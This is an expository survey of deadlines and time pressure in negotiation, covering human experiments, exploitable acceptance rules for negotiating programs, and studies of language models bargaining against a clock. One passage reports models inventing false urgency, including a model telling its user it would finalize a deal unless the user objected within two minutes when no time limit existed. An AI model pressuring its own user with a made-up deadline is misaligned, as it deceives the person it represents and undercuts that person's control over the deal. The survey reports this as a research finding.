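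"Time pressure" can mean at least two things in this research. Little time may remain before a break-off, which lowers the value of rejecting an offer, or a person may have to think fast. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) isolated the second by giving responders in an ordinary ultimatum game very little time to answer. Rejecting an offer in that game always leads to nothing, so thinking time should not affect the decision. Yet responders in a hurry rejected about 60% of offers, compared with 20% when they had plenty of time. The difference disappeared once people had played several times.

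The two effects can therefore work against each other, because a negotiator approaching a deadline has better reasons to accept an offer but less time to recognize them.

A longer deadline doesn't always make agreement more likely. Alberti, Fischer and colleagues (2017) compared a short negotiation with one that gave both sides twice as many chances to concede. People with more chances conceded less each time and failed to agree more often. The extra chances seem to have encouraged them to put off their concessions. The rules of this experiment limited the number of chances, whereas people in Karagözoğlu and Kocher's experiment could send as many proposals as they had time for.

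All of these bargainers knew when their time would run out. Some theories predict that uncertainty about the deadline removes delay, while others predict that delay remains. *Bargaining and Deadlines* (2025), an experiment registered by a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues, tests how such uncertainty, and payoffs that shrink over time, affect a buyer and a seller.

### What a refusal was really worth

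Most of the late agreements don't show whether people lower their acceptance thresholds correctly as time runs out, because nobody knows what would have happened if the person who accepted had refused. When a lawsuit settles on the morning of the trial, for example, there is no verdict to compare the settlement with.

The reverse ultimatum game without a deadline comes closest to providing the missing figure, because the same offers came up many times and responders often refused them. After a refusal of 12 tokens, the proposer ended the game in only 4 of 166 cases. A responder who refused 12 and planned to accept 13 could therefore expect

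(162/166) × 13 ≈ 12.7

which is slightly better than accepting. After a refusal of 13, proposers ended the game in 25 of 128 cases. Refusing 13 in the hope of 14 was worth

(103/128) × 14 ≈ 11.3

so a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted 13. Responders refused it 128 times out of 208.

A few of the responders who refused may have been hoping for much more than 14 tokens. But refusing would have left them better off only if the offers they eventually accepted had averaged more than 16 tokens, and the average accepted offer in this version was 13.34. A sense of fairness doesn't explain the refusals well either, since 13 tokens is more than half. The simplest explanation is that responders underestimated how many proposers would rather get nothing than accept less than an equal share. The mistake cost them less than two tokens, or about nine cents.

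There is no equally good calculation for the versions with a deadline, because the risk of refusing an offer depends on how much time is left. Many of the failures happened because time ran out. A responder who accepted 8 tokens with three seconds left was probably right, since there was hardly time for another offer, but one who accepted 8 with half a minute left might have got several more by refusing.

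Karagözoğlu and Kocher's results allow a rough comparison between bargaining and accepting the other side's opening proposal. In the ten-minute version, better performers earned 56% of the budget on average and weaker performers 39%, counting failed negotiations as zero. They would have earned less, about 50% and 31%, by accepting the other side's opening proposal. In the 90-second version, they earned only 41% and 27%, and either side would have done better on average by accepting.

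That comparison covers whole negotiations, so it can't show which refusals were mistakes. Someone could sensibly refuse an equal split with a minute left, intending to accept it at the end, and then find that the other person was waiting to do the same. Researchers could measure individual mistakes by having people bargain with a simulated opponent like the one in *TERMS-Bench*, because they can calculate the value of rejecting each of its offers.

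## How language models bargain against a deadline

At each turn, a language model that negotiates reads the conversation so far, writes a reply and marks whether it accepts. It has no separate acceptance rule. Nobody has programmed it to accept less as time runs out, and experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

### A job offer with the clock running

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, and each had a private table of points. Ten days of holiday gave the candidate 4,000 points and lowered the manager's score by only 1,200, while an early start gave the manager 4,000 and lowered the candidate's score by 1,200, so both could gain by trading one for the other. The best contract was worth 23,800 points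 to them combined. Either side could also leave for another candidate or employer worth 4,500 points.

The two sides had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the researchers counted each message against the clock at 150 words a minute, and told both sides this. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT when they tested it in November 2025, wrote about 93 words per message, or 37 seconds of speech, so there was time for about six messages under the shortest limit and nine under the longest.

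In half of the negotiations, the models received the time limit once, at the start. In the other half, each incoming message also began with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each figure in the first three rows is based on 100 negotiations.

| Time limit | Limit stated once | Time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
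| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed the offers. With or without it, the last proposal in a negotiation was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, more than twice the 9,000 they would get from their outside options. But for an offer of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times as high with the countdown. Loosening a program's acceptance rule by hand had much the same effect.

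### Turns and seconds

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, depending on the message limit. Five of the 500 negotiations failed, and in each case, one side had deliberately taken its outside option. Under the time limit, the same model had nearly always failed even though it exchanged 6.7 messages on average, which gave it enough chances to agree.

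The model can evidently relax its demands in time when it can count the turns left. When the deadline is set in minutes or seconds, it would first have to work out that the last turn has come. It had no clock, but it could have estimated the elapsed time from the length of the conversation and the speaking rate. It apparently didn't do this reliably, or didn't act on the estimate.

Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact. A limit on turns also removes the need to be brief, since a 200-word message uses no more of the limit than a 20-word one.

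The countdown also helped when only the model's processing time counted toward the limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, it raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84%. With 60 seconds, the share was already 83% without the countdown, and with two minutes or more every negotiation ended in a deal. These models reach agreement if they have enough time, but they lose deals when the deadline comes sooner and they continue at their usual pace.

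In a second scenario, where a start-up hires an animator, the countdown raised the share of deals from zero to only 3–5% under limits of six to eight minutes. So few deals are weak evidence about whether the effect also occurs in other negotiations.

### Urgency, reminders and arithmetic

The countdown may help because it tells the model how much time is left, or merely because it keeps mentioning the deadline. To test which, Sehgal and colleagues replaced it with a fixed sentence at every turn, warning the model that the deadline was approaching and telling it to act with urgency. This led to more deals than the countdown did, although the sentence did not state how much time was left. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models also responded to urgency outside negotiation, giving shorter answers when users said they were in a hurry.

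A sentence that never changes doesn't indicate when the model should concede. Like slack in the strict rule, it applies from the first reply, so the model may accept an early offer it should have refused.

In May 2026 the researchers tried two more kinds of help on three models. They either reminded the model of the total time limit at every turn or told it to estimate, before each reply, how much time was left by counting the words spoken so far and dividing by 2.5 words a second. They ran each test alongside new negotiations of the two original kinds, because the services that supply these models can change without notice.

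| Model | Help tested | Deals, limit stated once | Deals with this help | Deals, time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Reminder | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Reminder | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reminder | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16% | 14% | 35% |

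Repeating the limit helped a little or not at all. Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, and didn't help GPT-5-mini.

One reason may be that the formula counts only speech. In the original runs, GPT-5-mini usually ran out of time under limits that averaged 300 seconds, but the roughly 378 words it spoke per negotiation account for only 151 seconds. Its hidden reasoning, about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) before each message, probably took up much of the rest. A model that counted only its words would greatly overestimate the time it had left. For the other two models, speech accounted for more than 80% of the average limit, so their estimates would have been much closer.

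This can't be the whole explanation, because even when speaking took no time, GPT-5-mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time without the instruction but only 21% to 60% with it. The extra reasoning may itself have used up the available time, though Sehgal and colleagues don't establish the cause.

Models can be sensitive to wording even when they only have to judge whether an action can still meet its deadline. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025), models with perfect accuracy on such questions lost 25 to 62 percentage points when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

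### Models that talk or think too long

Sehgal and colleagues ran the main experiment on ten models or settings, all from 2025. The table shows eight of them, with results averaged over the three time limits. The message counts are from negotiations without the countdown.

| Model | Version | Messages per negotiation | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
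| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | April 2025 | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | November 2025 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | September 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | April 2025 | 1.9 | 0.0% | 3.0% |

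Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with its reasoning turned off or set to the maximum. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten comparisons.

Every model that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages almost always failed to reach a deal. GPT-5.1 wrote 216 words per message and took 86 seconds to deliver each one, so it could finish only two in the shortest negotiations. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent their time thinking. For models like these, the low deal rate is weak evidence of whether they would accept less near a deadline, because they had hardly begun to bargain when time ran out. Sehgal and colleagues make the same point about GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, and suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was simply poor at this negotiation.

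A high deal rate can also be misleading. The last proposals from Qwen3-8B with reasoning off were worth only about 9,100 points to the two sides together, roughly what both would have had from their outside options. The last proposals from GPT-5.1-chat-latest were worth 19,500.

No humans took part, so it isn't clear how far these models fall short of people who hear a time limit once and have no clock.

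### A simulated opponent in a hurry

Both sides in these tests were language models, so either could have caused a lost deal. TERMS-Bench avoids this ambiguity by using a simulated opponent. Zhang and colleagues built time pressure into that opponent in three ways.

The opponent becomes more likely to accept as the rounds go by. The time pressure on it grows with the square root of the share of rounds used, so in a ten-round negotiation, 32% of the total increase has happened after one round and 71% after five. The pressure therefore rises fastest at the start and more slowly as the deadline approaches.

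A more urgent opponent also opens less aggressively, concedes in larger steps and accepts more readily.

From the halfway point, the opponent may also walk away, but only if the model's current offer is worse than the opponent's limit. If it is worse by a tenth of the price range, the chance of a walk-out is 18% in round 5 and 43% in round 9. A model that holds out for a price within the opponent's limit risks only running out of rounds.

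Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, mostly ones available in spring 2026. When a deal was possible, 12 of them reached one at least 95% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did so only 52% of the time. The high agreement rates fit the earlier result for limits counted in turns. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) likewise found that even two small Llama models agreed in more than nine out of ten negotiations under a cap on messages.

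The models differed more in how much of the surplus they captured than in how often they reached a deal. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal 99.9% of the time but captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached one 99.3% of the time and captured 69%.

Opponents in a hurry should be easier to profit from. The next table compares the share of the surplus that several models captured from ordinary and urgent opponents, averaged over six styles of opponent. The last row shows the results for a simple formula that concedes 1% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

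| Negotiator | Ordinary opponents | Urgent opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fixed 1% concession | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Most models earned slightly more from urgent opponents, but so did the formula, whose concessions don't depend on the opponent. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the models detected the urgency and held out for more.

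The models' estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and stance didn't improve over ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for these traits closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible policy. It did much better when it was told the actual traits. GPT-4o-mini still did badly with full information, so its problem lay in choosing offers and deciding when to accept.

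Each model also negotiated in much the same way with every kind of opponent. For example, GLM-5.1 opened high and held firm, while Doubao compromised quickly. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when an opponent's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the models conceded too much in response to friendly messages and handled pressure poorly.

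### Pressure described in words

Some experiments put time pressure only in the instructions. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports negotiations over the price of a house between small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, with a seller's limit of $225,000 and a buyer's limit of $235,000. In one version the seller had a good alternative and plenty of time, and in another a poor alternative and little time. With full details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini sold at a median of $232,500 in both. GPT-o4-mini sold at $226,300 from the strong position and $235,000 from the weak one, although the stronger position should bring the higher price. Time and alternatives changed together, so the experiment can't show which the models mishandled.

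Models respond more sensibly to an explicit cost of delay. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and told the models how much value each round of delay would destroy. The models agreed 98.9% of the time but took three rounds on average, when the theoretical solution takes 1.25, and the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. They took even longer when the instructions didn't mention a cost of delay. The high agreement rate also included deals that one side should have refused, since the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest accepted none.

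Models sometimes invent time pressure. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in negotiations with a limited number of turns. When the models could consult the simulated user they represented, they made unsupported claims of urgency to that user in 2.5% of negotiations and to the other side in 0.9%. They gained nothing from these claims. One model told its user that it would finalize a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

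### Newer models with a clock

None of the results on GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 involves a time limit in seconds. The closest evidence for the newest models comes from tasks other than negotiation. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and gave them access to a clock.

| Model | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical error |
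|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | a factor of 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | a factor of 1.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | a factor of 2.9 |

When asked to work 16 times as long on a task, GPT-6 Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable 5.1 only about twice as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, much as GPT-5.1-chat-latest bargained at its usual pace whatever the time limit.

GPT-6 Astra would probably do far better than the 2025 models in the hiring negotiation if it could check the time. It might still lose some deals, because most of its errors were small overruns, typically about 15% on the shortest requests. An overrun of that size matters little to someone who asked for five minutes of work, but in the negotiation an acceptance that arrives after the deadline is worth nothing.

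## The risks of accepting too early or too late

A program that loosens its acceptance rule near the deadline saves deals it would otherwise lose, as long as its opponent doesn't expect the change. An opponent who expects it can withhold good offers until the program will accept a bad one.

### Exploiting a known rule

The combined rule with the window maximum scored highest in the tests by Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, but it is easy to exploit because the opponent's own bids determine the lowest offer the rule will accept.

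Suppose a program in a three-minute negotiation switches at T = 0.98, when 3.6 seconds remain, and starts comparing each offer with recent ones. Earlier, the opponent offered it 0.7, but from second 172 she offers only 0.30. At second 177 she offers 0.31. The program compares this offer only with those made since second 174, so it finds 0.31 to be the best and accepts it.

She doesn't need the extra 0.01. As Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker define the rule, an offer passes if it equals the best one in the window, so another 0.30 would be enough. If the floor is the window average, one mistaken bid also does her little harm. A single bid of 0.7 among nineteen bids of 0.30 raises the average only to 0.32, whereas the window maximum would stay at 0.7 until that bid dropped out.

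If the two are dividing a pie, the trick raises her share from 0.3 to 0.69. She risks little by trying it if there is time to go back to offering 0.7 after the program refuses. Otherwise, she gives up a certain 0.3 for a chance at 0.69, which is worth doing only if she is at least 43% sure that the program follows the rule. She might know this from published work, or from earlier negotiations in which the same program always settled in the last few seconds.

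People make a similar mistake. If a buyer raises her bid by $5,000, then $2,500, then $1,000, she seems close to her limit, even if she isn't. In seven studies with 2,311 participants, *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* found that shrinking concessions led recipients to misjudge the other side's limit and make less ambitious counter-offers. The effect was weaker when the concessions shrank too slowly or too fast, and most negotiators don't use the pattern unprompted.

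### Defences and their costs

The program could ignore recent bids and compare the offer with the value it expects from rejecting it. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the opponent will return to 0.7 in time if it refuses 0.31. Otherwise, the talks will break off with nothing for either side. Rejecting is then worth 0.42, so it should refuse. If the chance is only 40%, rejecting is worth 0.28, so it should accept.

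This defence weakens as time runs out. Once no further offer can arrive, the value of rejecting is the reservation value, and a program with nothing to fall back on should take 0.31. An opponent who can time her bid to be the last can therefore still get a low offer accepted. The house seller with a promise of $270,000 from another buyer is better protected, because he can refuse anything below 0.4 until the end. The method also depends on a good estimate of what the opponent will do next. If the program bases that estimate on her latest bids, she can manipulate the estimate in the same way as the window.

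Another defence is to remember the best offer the opponent has made and accept nothing lower. An opponent who once offered 0.7 then gains nothing by bidding 0.3 for a few seconds. But in Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker's tests, where no opponent was trying to exploit the rule, this longer memory led to more break-offs. With T = 0.99 in both cases, it lowered the average score by 0.024 compared with the window maximum.

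Whether the longer memory is worth that loss depends on how exploitative opponents react to a refusal. Suppose the window rule gets 0.31 from them. If they always return to 0.7 when the program holds out, the longer memory gains more than it loses once about 6% of opponents are exploitative. If they return only half the time and the other talks fail, that threshold is about 38%. An opponent who knows about the memory may also avoid making a generous offer early, since she could never take it back. Fershtman and Seidmann's negotiators delay for much the same reason.

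The program could instead hide its switching time or choose it at random. This would do little harm, because the exact value of T made no significant difference between 0.95 and 0.99, but it also achieves little by itself. If T could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.99, the opponent can bid 0.30 from time 0.80 onwards, and the window will be full of low bids whenever the switch comes. She has to keep this up for a fifth of the negotiation instead of the last few seconds, which matters only if delay hurts her or she might have reached a better deal in that time.

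Randomizing whether to loosen at all is more effective. An opponent who has no time to go back to 0.7 won't try the trick if the program loosens in fewer than 43% of negotiations. But the program then follows the strict rule in the rest, so it keeps at most about 0.034 of the 0.079 that loosening every time added to the average score.

A compromise would be a floor that starts at the best offer ever received and falls steadily to the reservation value by the deadline. In the example, the program wouldn't accept 0.31 until second 178.4, leaving the opponent 1.6 seconds to get her offer in. If it came late, both sides would lose everything, even in negotiations where she never meant to exploit the program.

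### The case for staying strict

The defences so far let the program concede but limit the damage. A stricter negotiator might refuse to concede at all, and let the other side know it. If the house buyer, whose limit is $280,000, is sure the seller will never take less than $275,000, she does better to pay that than to lose the house.

Ozyurt divides a "take it or leave it" offer into two threats, one to make no more concessions and one to leave unless the other side accepts. In his model, both threats are credible because some negotiators really are that obstinate and reasonable negotiators can convincingly imitate them. A party that can influence the deadline gains bargaining power.

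A strict acceptance rule can lead opponents to concede more, but only if they know about it. The tests that favoured looser rules couldn't detect this advantage because the opponents didn't know which rule they faced. A negotiator who keeps a strict rule secret likewise loses deals without gaining larger concessions.

But the buyer can be strict too. Suppose a strict seller holds out for $275,000, a strict buyer won't pay more than $255,000, and two flexible parties agree on a price halfway between.

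| Seller | Buyer | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | $265,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict | Flexible | $275,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Flexible | Strict | $255,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict | Strict | No sale | $0 | $0 |

If the seller thinks the buyer is less than two thirds likely to be strict, he expects to earn more by being strict. The buyer can reason the same way. If each is strict two thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing, but 44% of sales fail and each side averages about $8,300, little more than half of what each would earn if both were flexible. Strictness works best for the side that commits to it first and can prove it. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they lose the whole $30,000.

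There is little evidence that strictness forces concessions. In Renting and colleagues' tournament, the program that never conceded finished far behind the winner. People may also become less willing to concede when they face a tough opponent. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, found that time pressure had a weaker effect when the opponent was inflexible.

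Raising the stakes of a deadline doesn't reliably help either. In *Racing the clock*, Farber (2017) reviews deadlines in lawmaking, from agency rules to international negotiations. He finds that they often speed up decisions only modestly, and can encourage brinkmanship when the consequences of missing them would be very harsh.

### Dealing with the same opponent again

Being strict is more worthwhile when the same parties will deal again. Suppose the builder with ten houses to sell to one investor loses the first sale by holding out for $275,000, where a flexible seller would have made $15,000. If the investor then believes him and pays $275,000 instead of $265,000 for each of the other nine, the builder ends up $75,000 ahead of the flexible seller. Refusing a last-second offer of 0.31 can likewise be worthwhile if the opponent offers 0.7 the next time, since that one deal more than makes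 up for the loss.

But the investor has as much reason to build a reputation as she does. If they both hold out for three sales before she gives in, he finishes only $25,000 ahead and she finishes $115,000 behind. If he gives in first, those figures are reversed.

The prospect of future deals can also keep both sides flexible. A builder who has been splitting the surplus with an investor could gain an extra $10,000 in one sale by turning strict. But if the investor then becomes strict as often as he is, the builder makes about $8,300 on each later sale instead of $15,000, and after two more sales he has lost more than he gained. He has no such reason to stay flexible in a single sale to a stranger.

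A tactic that depends on a lie is riskier still when the parties will meet again. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, studied anonymous pairs who exchanged messages and offers over four consecutive games. A player who discovered a lie in one game could punish it by rejecting even a profitable offer in the next.

### The cost of running out of time

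A negotiator can also lose by waiting too long when nobody is trying to exploit him. Suppose he has an offer of 0.45, and if he refuses it he will receive one more, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Let q be the chance that time runs out first. With no fallback, waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − q)

so he should accept 0.45 once q exceeds 10%. For an offer of 0.40 the limit is 20%, and for 0.30 it is 40%. A fallback makes waiting safer. If he gets 0.2 from a break-off, he can hold out against 0.45 until q reaches about 22%.

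Refusing when there is no time left loses him 0.45, while accepting when there is plenty of time loses him only 0.05 on average. When he is unsure how much time he has, his choice depends only on the average risk. If he thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 40%, the average is 20%, and he should accept.

Refusing an offer can carry a 10% risk of missing the deadline surprisingly early. If refusing, getting the next offer and accepting it takes between 2 and 12 seconds, with every duration equally likely, the risk is already 10% with 11 seconds left.

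| Seconds left | Chance that time runs out first | Value of waiting | Loss from refusing 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0.50 | none (gains 0.05) |
| 11 | 10% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The exchange takes seven seconds on average, but the negotiator should accept once fewer than eleven seconds remain, so anyone who plans around the average will accept much too late.

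When to loosen a rule therefore depends on how fast the parties can reply, so a fixed share of the total time is a poor guide. In Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker's three-minute negotiations, programs that loosened with 3.6 seconds left, or 2% of the time, reached a deal almost every time. Waiting until the last 1.8 seconds raised the average value of a deal from 0.764 to 0.776 but lost about 2% of the deals, so the overall score hardly changed. Loosening with 2% of the time left would fail badly in the hiring negotiations between language models. Under a six-minute limit it would leave about seven seconds, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest needed about 37 seconds to deliver a message.

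### Offers that expire

An opponent can create a deadline to make waiting look worse than it is. The usual tool is an exploding offer, which the recipient must accept before he can find out what else is available. Armstrong and Zhou (2011), in *Exploding offers*, give examples from ordinary sales. A photography studio tells customers to choose their pictures the same day because it will destroy the negatives. A life insurer's quote is valid for ten days, but getting a quote from anyone else takes longer. Campaigners and regulators have tried to use EU consumer law to ban the practice.

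To see why a buyer might set a short deadline, suppose a buyer whose limit is $280,000 makes an offer on a house tonight. A second buyer will bid tomorrow, and that bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $250,000 to $300,000. If the first offer expires at midnight, the seller will compare it with tomorrow's average bid of $275,000, so the first buyer has to offer that much. The first buyer then gets the house for certain, at $5,000 below the limit.

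If the buyer leaves her offer open, the seller will wait for the rival bid and take the better of the two. Her best open offer is $265,000, which beats the rival bid 30% of the time and earns her $4,500 on average. An exploding offer is slightly better for her but worse for the seller, who makes $25,000 from it, compared with an average of $27,250 from the open offer. If she could pay up to $290,000, she would gain $15,000 from an exploding offer and only $8,000 from an open one. But if she could pay no more than $275,000, an exploding offer would earn her nothing, and she would do better to leave her offer open.

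An open offer helps the buyer because the seller won't accept a lower rival bid. Zorc and Tsetlin (2019) call this acceptance deterrence in *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives*. They advise exploding offers where the effect is weak, for example when alternatives are equally good throughout the search or the recipient can return to earlier ones. Longer deadlines are better where the effect is strong, as when the recipient knows exactly which alternatives are coming.

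INSEAD Knowledge's *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline*, written for managers, advises waiting before making an exploding offer, because a recipient who has just begun searching will probably turn it down. The proposer also needs time to search, and an ultimatum is less believable when it comes with an eager opening offer.

This reasoning leaves out what happens after the recipient accepts. Lau, Bart and colleagues (2014), in *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way*, ran hiring experiments in which recipients could reward or punish the proposer after taking the offer. Many proposers still chose exploding offers and earned substantially less, mainly because recipients retaliated. Fewer proposers chose such offers when the researchers encouraged them to think through the outcomes. Retaliation is a greater risk for an employer, who has to work with the recipient afterward, than for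 a house buyer who will never see the seller again. Zorc and Tsetlin also recognize the risk and recommend the shortest deadline that the recipient will find socially acceptable, ideally with a reason for it.

The pressure also depends on how binding an acceptance is. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker mention protocols that let a party back out of a deal for a penalty. If the penalty is 0.1, the recipient can accept an exploding offer of 0.45 tonight and keep looking. The option to switch to a better offer tomorrow makes this worth about 0.55 on average, after any penalty, compared with 0.5 for refusing and waiting.

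### Invented deadlines and threats to leave

A deadline may not be real. Abramson writes in *Time-Pressured Negotiations* that the most common false deadline is one that the parties can extend. He suggests testing a deadline by asking for more time and explaining why the delay would help the other side too. If the deadline is a trial date, both sides can ask the judge to move it.

Asking for more time first is sensible because a seller needs to be quite confident that a deadline is a bluff before ignoring it. Suppose the first buyer offers $272,500, worth 0.45, and says it expires tonight. If the deadline is false, the seller can wait for tomorrow's bid and still accept hers, and having both options is worth 0.60 on average. If the deadline is real and he refuses, suppose he ends up with nothing because the second buyer has heard about the refusal and withdrawn. He should refuse only if he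 is more than 75% sure that she is bluffing. He might find out without losing anything by asking for two more days.

A threat to walk away works the same way, even if the seller doesn't fully believe it. When he had one reply left and thought the buyer could pay at least $265,000, a 16% chance of losing her was enough to make him accept her bid. To judge a threat, he can ask whether she would gain by carrying it out. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker point out that leaving is normally irrational for a party with no outside option, since it ends up with nothing. Leaving early can be rational when both the deal and the outside option are losing value. A buyer who has a second house in view and expects its price to rise next week may well be serious about leaving.

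### Whether to reveal a deadline

Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, found that revealing their deadline helps negotiators, even though they expect it to make them do worse. Secrecy seems wise to them because deadlines put pressure on people, but Bannikova, Dery and colleagues (2020), in *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline*, note that the fear of revealing a deadline also contradicts the theory.

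One party's final deadline ends the talks for both, so a party that hides its deadline can get a worse deal. Suppose a seller must sell within ten days and lowers his price steadily from $300,000 to $250,000 over that time. The buyer thinks they have forty days and raises her bid steadily from $250,000 to $280,000 over that longer period. They meet after about nine days at $256,500. If he tells her about the deadline and she raises her bid over ten days instead, they meet after about six days at $268,750.

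People find it hard to see how a deadline affects each side, even when it is public. Bazerman and Chugh (2005), in *Bounded Awareness*, describe an earlier experiment by Moore in which a buyer and a seller both got nothing if they failed to agree. When one of them had a publicly known deadline, negotiators thought it put that party at a disadvantage, though it limited both equally.

In another of Moore's experiments, delay cost only one side money, which put that side at a real disadvantage. Moore let that side set a firm deadline, which would have replaced its private cost with a shared risk of ending without a deal. Most participants declined. A seller paying for the upkeep of an empty house is in the same position, and might benefit from announcing that he will take it off the market on Friday.

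A follow-up by Francesca Gino and Moore, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, reports that negotiators gained from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. This is weaker support than it appears because other researchers have challenged several of Gino's papers, and she conducted this study and collected and analysed the data, according to Moore's (2024) statement about the version published in 2008. He posted the statement on a site, set up after those challenges, where Gino's co-authors record who handled their data. He doesn't report a fault in this study, and its data are public.

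The mistaken belief may also be less firmly held than Moore's experiments suggest. In *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, Au and Lau (2015) found that it disappeared when people rated the deadline's general influence before estimating a price. When pairs then bargained under a tight deadline, the belief affected neither how often they failed to agree nor the prices they settled on. The belief probably does the most harm earlier, when a negotiator decides whether to mention the deadline.

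Disclosing a deadline helps only if the other side believes it, and people have reason for doubt because some deadlines are invented. A seller who can show a signed contract for his next house will be more convincing than one who just says he is in a hurry. Disclosure also won't help if the other side can use the deadline against him, as proposers in the reverse ultimatum game did to responders by holding back their offers until the end.

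A negotiator can reveal his deadline without revealing his rule for accepting offers. A buyer who knows that talks end on Friday has a reason to improve her bid by then. But if she also knows that he will accept her best bid from Friday afternoon, she has an incentive to keep all her bids that afternoon low.
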